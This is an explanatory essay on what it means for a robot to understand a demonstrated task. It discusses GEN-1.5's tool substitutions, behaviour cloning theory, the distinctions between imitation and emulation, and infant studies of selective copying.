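# What it means for a robot to understand a task it has been shown

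## How robots learn from demonstrations and what "the gist" could mean

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, is a way to teach a robot a task by showing it what to do instead of writing a program. A person performs the task, or guides the robot's arms through it, and a learning method turns the recordings into behaviour. Manufacturers took an interest in the early 1980s because programming factory robots by hand was tedious and costly (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008, *Robot Programming by Demonstration*). Those early systems broke a recorded movement into key points and played it back. Some current robots still succeed when the objects or tools change, which raises a question that the early systems did not: whether such a robot has understood what the demonstration was for.

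In August 2026 the American company Generalist AI took GEN-1.5, its large neural network for controlling robots, and trained it further on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. When the researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept the block in with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan instead, it lifted the block on the pan and tipped it into the bowl. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, written for the Chinese outlet GeekPark, describes a run in which the robot pushed the block onto the pan with its free hand. The company's own account, *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, adds that the robot also swept up several blocks, and brushed with either hand although the demonstrators had used only one.

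Before those five minutes, GEN-1.5 had gone through more than eight months of pretraining, the first stage in which a network trains on a large, general collection of data. Here the data were recordings of physical work in homes, warehouses and factories. If someone in those recordings had scooped toys into a bin with a dustpan, the robot's move would look more like recall than invention. So Generalist searched 1,891,392 scenes for the activities closest to the block task. The closest ones bore little resemblance to it, and as far as the company knows, no recording showed a dustpan being used this way.

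That check is useful but limited. It was a nearest-neighbour search by language, which presumably means that it ranked scenes by how closely their descriptions matched a description of the task, and the company calls the matches approximate. A clip described as "clearing the workbench" could contain the right scoop and still rank far down the list. The search also doesn't rule out that the data contained the components separately, since people often slide things onto flat objects and empty containers. So the combination was probably new to the model, though its components probably were not. Generalist also showed the banana and the dustpan only in videos and gave no success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how often the robot succeeds.

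### Two results that are easy to run together

GEN-1.5 became known for its ability to attempt a new task after a single demonstration, with no further training. Press reports have confused this with the case of the robot that used a banana instead of a brush, which had five minutes of additional training. *Робот сообразил использовать банан вместо щетки* (Фокин, 2026) mentions the banana in its headline and learning from one demonstration in the line beneath it, though the article itself correctly describes the additional training.

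The table lists the results separately. In the third column, a gradient step is one adjustment to the network's weights, the numbers it learns during training.

| What the robot got | Amount of demonstration | Gradient steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping with a brush, then a banana or dustpan | 5 minutes | Some; number unpublished | Videos, no success rate |
| One demonstration of a new task | 3 to 12 seconds | 0 | 59% average success on ten tasks |
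| Brief training on a new task | 1 minute | 1 | 66.5% on a held-out task |
| Slightly longer training on a new task | 5 minutes, about 50 demonstrations | 10 | 83% average success on ten tasks |

The ten tasks were short and simple, such as opening a zip, unscrewing a jar and pulling a banknote out of a wallet. The standard deviations were 10 percentage points for the 59% and 9 for the 83%. Li notes that all the central figures come from the company, which has not published enough for anyone else to reproduce the model. Li also reports that Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at NVIDIA, cautioned that whether one demonstration is enough depends on how different the new task is from the pretraining data. If the test zips and jars closely resembled ones in the recordings, success with them would not show that the robot can learn unfamiliar tasks.

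### Learning by predicting the demonstrator

A demonstration here means a recorded or observed performance of a task that a robot is meant to learn from. Generalist records most of its human data with a pair of handheld grippers, so each recording contains both the sensor data and the grippers' movements. A policy is the function, now usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movements.

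Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that take in camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot movements. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* uses the term more narrowly, for policies that adapt a network already trained on pictures and text to produce actions. GEN-1.5 accepts language along with video, so it fits the broader definition. But Generalist says in *Beyond World Models* (2026) that it has never called its models VLAs, and that it trained about 99% of the parameters of GEN-1, the predecessor of GEN-1.5, from scratch.

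The basic method behind most of these systems is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. It starts by cutting every recording into moments. Each moment $t$ yields a pair: an observation $o_t$ (camera images, positions of the joints) and the action $a_t$ that the demonstrator took. In the simplest version the pairs from all the demonstrations go into one pool $D$, and their order no longer matters. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ with the lowest loss:

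$$L(\pi) = -\sum_{(o_t,\,a_t)\in D} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action in that situation. When this probability is close to one, its logarithm is close to zero and the moment adds almost nothing to the loss; when it is tiny, the moment adds a lot. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) writes the same objective as maximising the sum without the minus sign. Once trained, the robot observes, draws an action from the policy, carries it out, and repeats until the task is over.

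The formula has no term for the block or the bowl. A recording in which the block lands on the floor would enter the sum in the same way as one in which it lands in the bowl; people pick out the successful recordings beforehand. A cloned policy can still contain information about the goal. The bowl's position is a very good predictor of where the brush will go next, so a network trained to predict the brush's movement may well learn to track the bowl, but only as far as doing so improves the prediction. Generalist has not published the full training recipe of GEN-1.5, but it measured pretraining progress by the model's error in predicting the next action on held-out recordings, so the same caveat applies.

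### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning has long had the weakness that the policy trains on situations the demonstrator reached but must act in situations created by its own actions. Suppose the brush comes down a centimetre too far to the left, and the block turns and slides sideways to a spot where no demonstrator left it. The policy now has less relevant training data for its next prediction, so a worse error becomes more likely, and the robot drifts further from the situations it trained on.

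*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic statement. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the demonstrator's situations, its extra cost over a task of $T$ steps can reach $T^2\epsilon$. This is because there are $T$ occasions for a first mistake, each with an average probability of $\epsilon$, and in the worst case a mistake spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a hundred steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 10 per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't affect later steps.

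Their remedy, DAgger, lets the partly trained policy act while the expert gives the right action for each situation the policy reaches. DAgger then adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the policy. If the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the total error grows only in proportion to $T$.

Later work has proved both better and worse bounds. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that the error of plain behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss above need not grow with the length of the task, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that the set of candidate policies is not too complex and includes the expert's own. But such guarantees require matching the expert in a very strict sense, as *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out,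 and a robot can't do this when the expert is deterministic and actions vary continuously, as the angle of a wrist does. The paper proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can then make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system where disturbances die away on their own. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and more elaborate policies can too, including diffusion policies, which build an action by gradually removing noise from a random guess.

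Another remedy is to predict a chunk of actions at once, say the next ten or twenty, and nearly all large robot policies now do this. Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking raised average success from 68.9% to 89.2% on a simulated suite of 90 tasks, and from 28.0% to 75.2% on a fiddly task of hanging up a tool. On the 90 tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from a slightly out-of-date observation did better still, at 94.0%, partly because an older observation predates the latest errors.

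In one of the tasks, opening a drawer, the human demonstrators paused when they reached the handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. Nothing in the scene changes during the pause, so a policy whose only input is the present moment has no information about how long it has waited, and at every step it waits or moves with some probability. Policies with chunks or delays reproduce the pause and go on to open the drawer. But a policy can fit the recorded pauses perfectly without learning what they were for. If the demonstrators were checking their grip, they would pause longer at a greasy handle, and the policy might not.

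GEN-1.5 may be robust partly because its pretraining data includes mistakes. Li reports Fan's view that the human recordings probably matter because they include fumbles, second attempts and recoveries that would have been cut from a tidier dataset. If so, the data happened to include many examples similar to those DAgger collects deliberately. This is a conjecture, and Generalist says it cannot yet identify where the model's new abilities come from.

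### Training on a demonstration and prompting with one

A robot with a pretrained policy can learn a new task in two ways, which *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes by where the task information is stored. Fine-tuning trains the policy further on a small amount of data for one task, changing its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_{\text{task}}$. In-context imitation leaves $\theta$ unchanged and puts the demonstration in the model's input with the current camera images, so the policy behaves as it did before once the demonstration is removed.

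GEN-1.5 takes thirty seconds of input. A demonstration of three to twelve seconds fills part of that window, the latest observations fill the rest, and the model outputs a hundred movements per second. Nobody trained it to use demonstrations this way. Its pretraining data consisted of unbroken stretches of activity, with no sudden jumps like the one from the end of a demonstration to the robot's own table. Generalist's tentative explanation is that manual work is repetitive. Someone who has put in one screw usually puts in another, so a network has to detect the pattern and continue it to predict such recordings well.

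Neither method teaches the robot much in the ordinary sense. Seconds of video cannot convey how to grip, push and let go, so the robot must already have these skills, and the demonstration indicates which ones to use. Even with fine-tuning, ten gradient steps changed the weights of GEN-1.5 by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this as a sign that the training slightly rearranges existing knowledge, and compares it to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. The percentage alone is weak evidence for this, because small changes to a large network's weights can have large effects on what it does.

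The effect of fine-tuning supports the idea better. Improvisation became more common with fewer fine-tuning steps, presumably because a lightly trained model stays closer to its broad pretraining. If so, more training on the demonstrations makes the robot follow them more closely, and its improvisation with the banana comes less from the five minutes of brushing than from the eight months before. Whether the robot understood the demonstration then depends partly on what it had already learned.

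### Verbatim and gist

People often say that a robot like this one "got the gist", a term with a fairly exact meaning in the psychology of memory. Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store two kinds of memory trace from an experience. A verbatim trace preserves surface details, such as exact words and numbers, while a gist trace preserves the meaning. Someone who hears that a farmer has eleven cows and three dogs may soon forget both numbers and still be sure that there are more cows. According to the theory, the two traces form in parallel, so the gist is not a summary made later from the verbatim memory. People can retrieve either trace without the other, and the verbatim trace usually fades sooner. That would explain a well-known memory error in which people who study a list containing *bed*, *rest*, *tired* and *dream* often report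 afterwards, with some confidence, that it also contained *sleep*. They would be relying on the gist of the list after forgetting its exact words.

In a sweeping task, the verbatim details include the path of the brush, its speed and the colour of the bowl. The gist is whatever has to stay the same for a new performance to count as the same task. This extends the psychologists' notion a little. For Brainerd and Reyna, a gist is something in a person's memory, whereas the gist of a task is a standard that a performance can meet or miss. A robot might meet that standard even if nothing in its network deserves to be called a gist trace.

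Brainerd and Reyna also allow for several gists of one experience, some coarser than others. In the brush case, the task may have been to sweep the block into the bowl, to get it there with whatever tool was at hand, or just to get it there. The banana run fits all three descriptions. The dustpan run fits only the last two, and a robot that picked the block up in its gripper and dropped it in would fit only the last. None of these is the right gist in every case, because the manner is sometimes part of the goal. Huang and colleagues, for example, mention a robot that gets an object to the correct place but fails to hold it by the handle, which the demonstration required.

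Robotics has long had a working answer to what the gist of a demonstration is. Billard and colleagues separate the question of what to imitate from how to imitate it with a different body or in a different place. One common way to decide what to imitate is to compare several demonstrations made under slightly different conditions and treat whatever stays the same in all of them as essential. In one of their examples, a robot learns to move a chess queen forward from demonstrations in which the hand starts in different positions. Because the starting position varies, the robot ignores it and learns the movement relative to the pieces, which stays the same.

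The rule that whatever stays the same across demonstrations is essential to the task gives an odd result for the sweeping robot. The brush was there throughout the five minutes of demonstrations, so by this rule it is essential and the dustpan run is a failure, yet hardly anyone who watches the video would say so. Since the demonstrations never varied the tool, the idea that it is replaceable came either from pretraining or from the viewers, who bring their own idea of what one does with a block and a bowl.

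Some of the model's other improvisations show the viewers' role more clearly. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, GEN-1.5 moved it aside, put the block in, and sometimes laid the paper back on top, after a single gradient step on data that included no paper. Versions of the model that Generalist had fine-tuned only to put one block into one bowl sometimes went on to sort blocks by colour. The company presents the sorting as a kind of physical common sense, and it may be, but nobody asked for it. If the robot had swept the block onto the floor instead, people would have called it an error. They would judge the two actions differently mostly because they like tidy blocks.

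### What there is to understand

"Understanding the demonstration" can mean at least three things, and discussions of robots often slide from one to another.

One possible meaning of "the gist" is the goal of the task, which here is for the block to end up in the bowl. A learner that understands the goal can tell success from failure and recognise different ways of reaching the same result. To infer the goal from a demonstration, the learner looks for the one that best explains what the demonstrator did. Researchers often model this inference with Bayes' rule. Changing the tool tests fairly directly whether the learner has understood the goal, which is why the dustpan example is so striking.

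Another meaning of "the gist" is *why each step is there*. The brush goes behind the block because a push from behind moves the block forwards, and the hand pauses at the drawer because the grip may not hold. A cook can follow a recipe successfully without knowing why the dough has to rest, and the gap in understanding shows only when something changes, such as when the kitchen is very cold. To test whether a robot understands the reason for a step, one can remove the reason and see whether the robot drops the step, or make the reason more pressing and see whether the robot lengthens the step. The paper over the bowl comes close to such a test, since a covered bowl requires an extra step.

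The last is *why anyone wants it done*. A parent sweeps up blocks so that nobody treads on them. The people in Generalist's recordings presumably swept up a block because the company needed the recordings, which a robot couldn't learn by watching them. Knowing what a task is for matters most when carrying it out would defeat the purpose, for example when the bowl has somebody's breakfast in it. Neither the banana nor the dustpan example shows whether the robot understands a task's purpose. People who lift a cover usually put it back, and a model of human movements could learn that habit without any notion of what people want. The robot may therefore have returned the sheet of paper without taking into account that somebody wanted the bowl covered.

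People can also have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. An assembly worker may know what to do and why each step is necessary but not what the finished part is for, while the customer who ordered it knows only what it is for. Most claims that a robot has understood a task rest on its success in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. Does such success show that the robot has grasped what to do, why the steps are there, or why anyone would want the block in the bowl?

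## Copying movements, reproducing results and acting on a purpose

A learner can copy some parts of a demonstration and leave out others, so it matters what exactly it took from what it saw. In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, Carpenter and Call distinguish three kinds of information that an observer can pick up: the demonstrator's actions, their results, and the demonstrator's goal. The usual terms psychologists use to compare social learning across species stand for combinations of these. Suppose someone holds a tightly closed jar under the hot tap and then twists off the lid.

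| Taken from the demonstration | Usual term | What the observer does with the next jar |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Mimicry | Holds it under the tap and twists, with no idea what this is for |
| Result | Emulation | Gets the lid off somehow, perhaps with a knife |
| Goal | Goal emulation | Gets the lid off, even if the demonstrator tried and failed |
| Actions, result and goal | Imitation in the strict sense | Uses the hot water in order to loosen the lid |

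The strict imitator copies an action as a means to a goal, and so has a reason to skip the hot water when the lid is already loose. Carpenter and Call later added context as a fourth kind of information, because the same movements can serve different goals in different circumstances. For example, someone who rakes in a piece of rotten food is probably not trying to get the food.

Researchers agree more on these distinctions than on what to call them. *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans* uses the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's definition, on which an action is imitation if watching the model causes the copier's body parts to move in the same way relative to one another. This definition doesn't involve intentions, so the behaviour labelled mimicry in the table would count as imitation. *Two-action task, testing imitative social learning in kea (Nestor notabilis)* (Suwandschieff, Wein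 and colleagues, 2023) starts from an older definition of imitation as copying a novel or otherwise improbable act. A pretrained robot may hardly ever imitate by that standard, since it mostly recombines movements it could already make.

Emulation is just as contested. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* lists four varieties, in which the observer learns from how the object moved, what the object turned out to allow, the end state alone, or a goal it attributes to the demonstrator. Showing that a cockatoo attributes goals is very hard, so the paper also uses the more cautious label "result emulation", which doesn't assume that it does. Similar caution seems right when describing what robots learn.

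In a review of robots that imitate humans, Breazeal and Scassellati (2002) observed that robotics papers often use "imitation" for any kind of social learning. They reserved "true imitation" for a robot that acquires both the goal of a new task and the manner of achieving it from a demonstration. They also noted that engineers could specify the mechanism inside their machines exactly, whereas researchers studying animals had to infer an animal's mechanisms from its behaviour. That advantage has shrunk with large neural networks, because engineers know how they trained a network but have to find out what it learns from a demonstration largely by testing it.

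Many researchers think imitation is rarer than emulation because it is more complex. *The direct perception hypothesis* argues that emulation is the more complex of the two, because an imitator can see the means it needs, while an emulator has to come up with different ones. This argument works best when the imitator and the demonstrator have similar bodies. It is weaker for robots, because copying the means is a problem in itself for them.

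### What counts as the same action

A human hand has five fingers, and a typical gripper has two jaws that open and close, so a robot cannot exactly repeat the demonstrator's hand movements. In *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning*, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn describe the general problem as finding actions for the imitator's own body that lead from a corresponding starting point through corresponding subgoals. Dolphins that copied people, for example, raised their tails when the people raised their legs. The problem also arises between two humans. If the person facing you raises her left arm, you could raise your left arm or, as in a mirror, your right.

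Their formal version uses two relations. The relation $\Phi$ pairs states $x$ of the imitator and its surroundings with states $y$ of the demonstrator and hers. The relation $\Psi$ pairs the imitator's action sequences $s$ with the demonstrator's action sequences $t$. It uses sequences because one human movement may take a robot several. Together they form a correspondence if

$$(x,y)\in\Phi \ \text{ and } \ (s,t)\in\Psi \ \Rightarrow\ (xs,\,yt)\in\Phi,$$

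where $xs$ is the state that results from doing $s$ in state $x$. In words, corresponding actions that begin in corresponding states must lead to corresponding states. If closing the jaws corresponds to closing the hand, then a cup between the jaws has to correspond to a cup in the hand. If the cup keeps slipping out, the pairing was wrong.

Engineers still make some of these pairings manually. *JEDI* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) lets a robot learn from videos of human hands. It tracks the wrist, the tips of the thumb and index finger, and the gap between them, and matches these to points on the gripper, which has no counterpart for the other three fingers.

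Many correspondences usually satisfy the condition, so the imitator also needs a measure of how good a copy is. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn divide the demonstration into $k$ pieces, with actions $t_1,\dots,t_k$ and resulting states $y_1,\dots,y_k$. The imitator then looks for its own actions $s_i$ and states $x_i$ that make the total error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((y_i,t_i),(x_i,s_i)\big)$$

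The error measure $d$ largely determines the kind of copying. A measure that compares only actions produces mimicry, and one that compares only states produces emulation. The number $k$ sets how finely the copy has to follow the original. With $k=1$, only the overall outcome counts. Imitation requires both actions and states to match at many points.

The formula captures less of imitation than the table does. An error measure can penalise a robot for twisting the lid before heating it, but it can't require that the robot heat the lid *because* heat loosens it. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn acknowledge this. They describe matching behaviour independently of the mechanism behind it, and they remark that students can learn to solve problems by following a procedure without understanding why it works. Their definition of a goal also requires little. A goal is a state of affairs that benefits the agent,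 or one that an observer attributes to it, and in that sense bacteria swimming towards food have goals too.

### One demonstration, several correct copies

Suppose a person slides a cup along a table from the 20 cm mark to the 30 cm mark, which leaves it 10 cm short of a plate at 40 cm. The robot then starts with the cup at 15 cm and the plate at 45 cm. What would count as doing the same thing?

If $d$ compares only movements, the gripper goes to the 20 cm mark, closes on nothing and travels 10 cm to the right. If $d$ compares how far the object moved, the cup ends up at 25 cm. If it compares final positions on the table, the cup goes to 30 cm. If it compares the cup's final position relative to the plate, the cup goes to 35 cm. Each copy matches the demonstration exactly by its own measure but not by the others. Most people would probably choose 35 cm, because cups belong next to plates,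 but if the person was moving the cup out from under a dripping shelf, placing it at 35 cm would achieve that purpose only by luck.

Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, tested such measures on a recording of a person rearranging three blocks on a table. They started the copy from a different layout and judged the red block by its final position, the green one by the distance it moved, and the blue one by its position relative to the other blocks. A simulated robot arm could follow the resulting plan, and so could three small simulated vehicles, each standing in for a block. The paper notes that these measures all give the same copy when both layouts start out the same and the blocks move in the same order. A robot's success from the original layout is therefore no evidence of which measure it has, in effect, learned.

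How finely to copy is a separate choice. *Learning How to Do Things with Imitation*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, used chess pieces to represent different bodies. A queen made a series of moves, and the other pieces tried to reproduce only its final square, the end point of each move, or every square it crossed. A rook that copied only the final square skipped much of the queen's route. A bishop couldn't reach the final square because that square was the wrong colour, but it visited every square of its own colour along the queen's path.

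The king's copy depended on how the researchers measured distance. Suppose its next target is three squares to the right. If distance is the number of columns plus the number of rows still to go, a diagonal step leaves two columns and one row, so the king is still three away and steps straight to the right instead. If distance is the larger of the two numbers, a diagonal step leaves a distance of two, just as a straight step would. With this second measure, the king strayed from the queen's line but still reached all the required squares, so it had copied her correctly even though its path no longer looked like hers.

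### What to imitate

To choose between such copies, a robot has to decide *what to imitate*. Saunders, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, in *What is an Appropriate Theory of Imitation for a Robot Learner?*, give the example of a robot that watches a driver and could copy either the turning of the key or the starting of the car. Only the second is useful in a car with a start button. Breazeal and Scassellati describe the perceptual side of the problem. A robot has to work out which of a demonstrator's actions belong to the task, which are part of the teaching (such as holding an object up to show it) and which are accidental.

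The block-moving system had a module for this question, but the researchers answered it themselves by choosing the measures in advance. They left automatic discovery of the measures to later work. One attempt at such discovery is the rule of keeping whatever stays the same across demonstrations. A large network trained on recordings has no explicit measure that anyone chose. Its training still favours some copies over others, but nobody can identify that preference by reading the code.

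Some roboticists use the word "understanding" to mean correctly working out what to imitate. Demiris and Johnson (2007), in *Simulation theory of understanding others*, start from the theory that people make sense of others by running their own decision-making "off-line" on pretend inputs. Similarly, the robot recognises an action using the same systems that it uses to produce it. It feeds them the demonstrator's situation instead of its own and holds back the resulting movement. In the chapter's experiments, understanding a demonstrated behaviour "equates to inferring its goal in terms of sensorimotor states" and implies no inference about the demonstrator's emotions, motives or intentions.

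A sensorimotor state is roughly what the robot's sensors register together with the position of its body, for instance a cup in view beside a plate and an open gripper. In Demiris and Meltzoff (2008), the imitator compares its current state with the goal, and the comparison drives its movements. This definition of a goal is modest but useful, because an experimenter can test it without settling any question about robot minds. It doesn't cover why anyone would want the cup there, but it does cover more than the location of objects. Pressure on the fingertips is also part of a sensorimotor state, so a goal in Demiris and Johnson's sense could include how hard to press.

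### When the manner is the point

How much a robot needs to copy the movements it is shown depends on the task. Carpenter and Call think that infants give copying actions a lower priority than copying goals, and that ranking suits robots that have to cope with new tools. It is clearly right for painting a wall. As the chess paper notes, a wider brush or a ladder makes no difference to whether the wall ends up covered, and someone who makes all the right arm movements too far from the wall has failed. In the paper's other example, a dance lesson, the pupil has to copy the movements, and walking straight to the spot where the instructor finished would reproduce only the end state.

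Like dancing, ordinary tasks can have a required manner, such as a fixed order of steps. Liang and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that put two objects into a container, using demonstrations of both orders for each pair of objects. The instruction didn't indicate the order, and the final scene was the same either way, so the usual success test would have passed a robot that ignored the order.

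The JEDI system compresses each demonstration into eight short codes and gives them to the policy as input. A version that learned to compress demonstrations only by predicting actions followed the demonstrated order in 52.2% of runs, close to the 50% expected by chance. The full system also learned to predict from the codes what the next key moment of a new run would look like, and was trained to predict worse when the codes came from a demonstration of the same task done differently. It followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of runs on pairs of objects it hadn't trained on.

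Part of that gain came from training labels that marked which demonstrations differed in manner. Using the labels without the prediction gave 73.5%. In another test, the researchers labelled only differences in order, not in grasp height. JEDI still matched the demonstrated height in 70.5% of runs, compared with 52.2% for the labels-only version, so it learned some of the manner without labels for it.

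A robot that follows the order probably doesn't treat it as part of the goal in any strong sense. Software generated these demonstrations in both orders, and neither order had a reason that the robot could have grasped. Its behavior is closer to mimicry than to strict imitation, though it copies steps instead of muscle movements. Following the order would still be desirable if there were a reason for it that the demonstrator never explained. When the instruction named one order and the demonstrations showed the other, JEDI completed the instructed order in 78.8% of runs.

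Force is harder to copy than order because it may not be visible. Light and heavy wiping can follow almost the same path and look much alike on video. In *Contact Trajectory Prompting* (2026), Nie, Zang and colleagues put sensors on a gripper's fingertips and included the recorded forces in the demonstration given to the robot. A version whose demonstration contained only positions could still feel the surface as it wiped, but the forces it applied after light, medium and heavy demonstrations overlapped. With the forces included, the robot wiped lightly, moderately or hard as shown, even though its training had contained no separate group of medium-strength wipes.

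In another test, the robot finished the job with matching force in 91.7% of light trials and 83.3% of heavy ones. The criterion was fairly lenient, since the force only had to stay within one standard deviation of the demonstrated average for at least half of the wiping, but the comparison with the position-only version doesn't depend on that threshold. The comparison also makes failures harder to diagnose. A robot that presses too hard after watching a video may not have misunderstood the demonstration, because the video may not have shown how hard to press.

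Nie and colleagues tested no fragile objects, but the pressure that cleans a worktop could scratch a camera lens. This doesn't rule out defining the gist as the end state, because a scratched lens is a different end state from a clean one. The wall painter who drips on the floor has likewise left the room in the wrong condition. Fragile objects therefore show only that an end state has to include more than where things are.

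The reply doesn't work for the two objects in the container, because both orders leave the same scene behind, and it works even less well for the dance. If the final scene included its history, as the state of a container *into which the milk went first*, then any manner could be part of an end state, and the definition would rule nothing out. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn avoid this by allowing a goal to be a configuration of states, a sequence of actions, or both. On that view, the gist of a task includes as much of the manner as the goal does, which may be none of it, as with the painted wall, or nearly all of it, as with the dance.

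The robot that learned to sweep a block into a bowl therefore showed at most emulation in the dustpan run. That run kept the gist of the task only if sweeping was not part of the goal.

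## Selective copying in infants, children and apes

Harold Bekkering and colleagues asked children aged three to six to copy an adult who touched one of his ears, sometimes by reaching across his body with the opposite hand. Gergely reports in *What should a robot learn from an infant?* that the children almost always touched the correct ear but very often used the nearer hand. Psychologists call this selective copying, and many take it as a sign that the observer understands the goal, since copying only what serves the goal requires some way of telling it apart from the rest. A child who copied every movement would also have reached across, and a child who didn't understand the goal would often have touched the wrong ear.

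But reaching across is also awkward, so the children may have dropped it just to save effort. Better experiments avoid this problem by keeping the movement the same and changing the reason for it, or by never showing the goal.

### Finishing what an adult failed to do

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) gave forty 18-month-olds five objects that his laboratory had built, so that no child could have played with them before. They included a dumbbell that came apart with a firm pull and a string of beads with a cylinder to drop it into. Ten children saw an adult complete the task with each object. Ten others saw him try and fail three times with each one. For example, his hand slipped off the dumbbell, or the beads fell beside the cylinder. He kept a neutral face and said nothing about failing. A third group of ten saw him handle the objects aimlessly, and the last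 ten saw no demonstration.

The children who had seen only failures completed the intended act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% after successful demonstrations, 20% after aimless handling and 24% after no demonstration. They took about five seconds on average, and Meltzoff found no sign of trial and error on the videotapes. They could presumably have copied the failures, since nine of the ten children shown aimless handling copied at least one of the adult's movements. When a child's hands slipped off the dumbbell, the child pulled harder and stopped only when it came apart.

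Meltzoff then showed the dumbbell to sixty more children. Half saw a person's hand slip off it, and half saw a machine with pincers make the same movement. The two groups watched equally closely, but 60% of the children who saw the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the machine. Meltzoff concluded that 18-month-olds interpret what people do, but not what things do, in terms of goals. He left open whether they also think of the person as having an intention, because a child could see an action as aimed at something without thinking about mental states.

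Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, suspected a simpler cause. When the adult failed, the beads brushed the rim of the cylinder, whereas in the aimless handling they landed clear of it. Seeing the beads touch the cylinder might be enough to suggest putting them inside. In one experiment, 19-month-olds saw each object before and after the action, but a screen hid what the adult did. In another, infants saw only the relevant parts placed next to each other. Within the twenty seconds allowed, infants in both conditions performed as many of the intended acts as infants who had watched the adult fail or succeed. The successful demonstration had an advantage only when the researchers counted just each infant's first action.

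This explanation fits the beads better than the dumbbell, which is a single object until someone pulls it apart. Meltzoff used the dumbbell in the machine experiment, so that result counts against the idea that the movement alone suggested the result to the children. But he didn't test what children do after a machine *succeeds*, and they may be less inclined to copy machines. The children may well have relied on the adult's aim with one toy and on the look of the objects with another.

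Age also affects whether infants complete the failed acts. Huang, Heyes and Charman mention a 1999 study by Bellagamba and Tomasello in which 18-month-olds completed them and 12-month-olds seldom did.

### Switching on a lamp with the forehead

In an earlier experiment by Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult light up a panel by touching it with his forehead. A week later, two thirds of them did the same, though using a hand would have been easier. That looks like the opposite of selective copying, and it puzzled Gergely, whose experiments had suggested that even younger infants expect people to act efficiently.

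In one of those experiments, twelve-month-olds watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a large circle until they lost interest. Then the barrier disappeared, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, and they looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was new to them. When the barrier had been out of the way from the start, so that the jump served no purpose, infants looked equally long at both.

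Gergely and his colleague Gergely Csibra explain such results with the "principle of rational action". An infant relates an action to a goal and to the circumstances, and expects the most efficient action the circumstances allow. Given any two of these, the infant can work out the third. For example, if a screen hides the middle of the scene and the circle jumps, infants expect a barrier behind the screen. The infant can do all this without thinking about what anyone believes or wants.

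The principle also gives infants a reason to copy the adult's use of her forehead. Her hands were free, so an infant who assumes she acts efficiently might conclude that using the forehead has some advantage that isn't obvious. If her hands had been busy, that would explain why she used her forehead, and an infant with free hands would have no reason to do the same.

Gergely, Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested this in 2002. The adult pretended to be cold, put a blanket around her shoulders, and touched the lamp with her forehead. In the hands-free condition, she laid her hands on the table before touching the lamp, and 9 of 13 infants (69%) later used their foreheads. In the hands-occupied condition, she held the blanket closed with both hands, and only 3 of 14 (21%) used theirs. Her action was the same in both conditions, but her reason for it appeared to differ. If Gergely is right, the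 infants who copied the odd movement and those who dropped it were reasoning in the same way, and a researcher can see this only by comparing the two groups.

All the infants pressed the lamp with a hand, and those who also used the forehead did so only after the hand had worked. Gergely suggests that they wanted to find out what the forehead was good for. Cognition and Culture's *Relevance-based emulation as a tool for knowledge transmission and technical innovation* presents the related view that a puzzling demonstration can prompt learners to try their own variants instead of copying it exactly.

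### Posture, blankets and other explanations

In 2011, Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering, proposed that motor resonance, rather than reasoning about efficiency, explained what the infants did. On this account, infants copy a movement more readily when it matches one they can make themselves. A 14-month-old who leans forward to touch a lamp with the forehead puts both hands on the table for support. The adult in the hands-free condition also had her hands on the table, but the adult holding the blanket did not.

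*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments by Paulus and colleagues, among others. In the most informative condition, the adult rested her hands on the table with a ball in each. Her hands were busy, so the principle of rational action seems to predict little copying, yet infants copied most in this condition and the one where her hands were free. In a later experiment, Paulus and colleagues mounted the lamp so that infants could reach it without leaning on their hands, and the difference between conditions disappeared.

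In another of their experiments, infants had a good reason to use the forehead. The adult pressed the lamp with her hand and nothing happened, then touched it with her forehead and it lit up. A large button held her blanket closed and her hands hung free underneath. Infants still used their foreheads less often than in the original hands-free condition. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that infants may not know what a button does and may have assumed the hidden hands were busy. The lamp was also switched off when the infants got it, so those who tried a hand first might have decided it was broken. These objections are fair but don't affect the result with the balls, which comes from a different paper.

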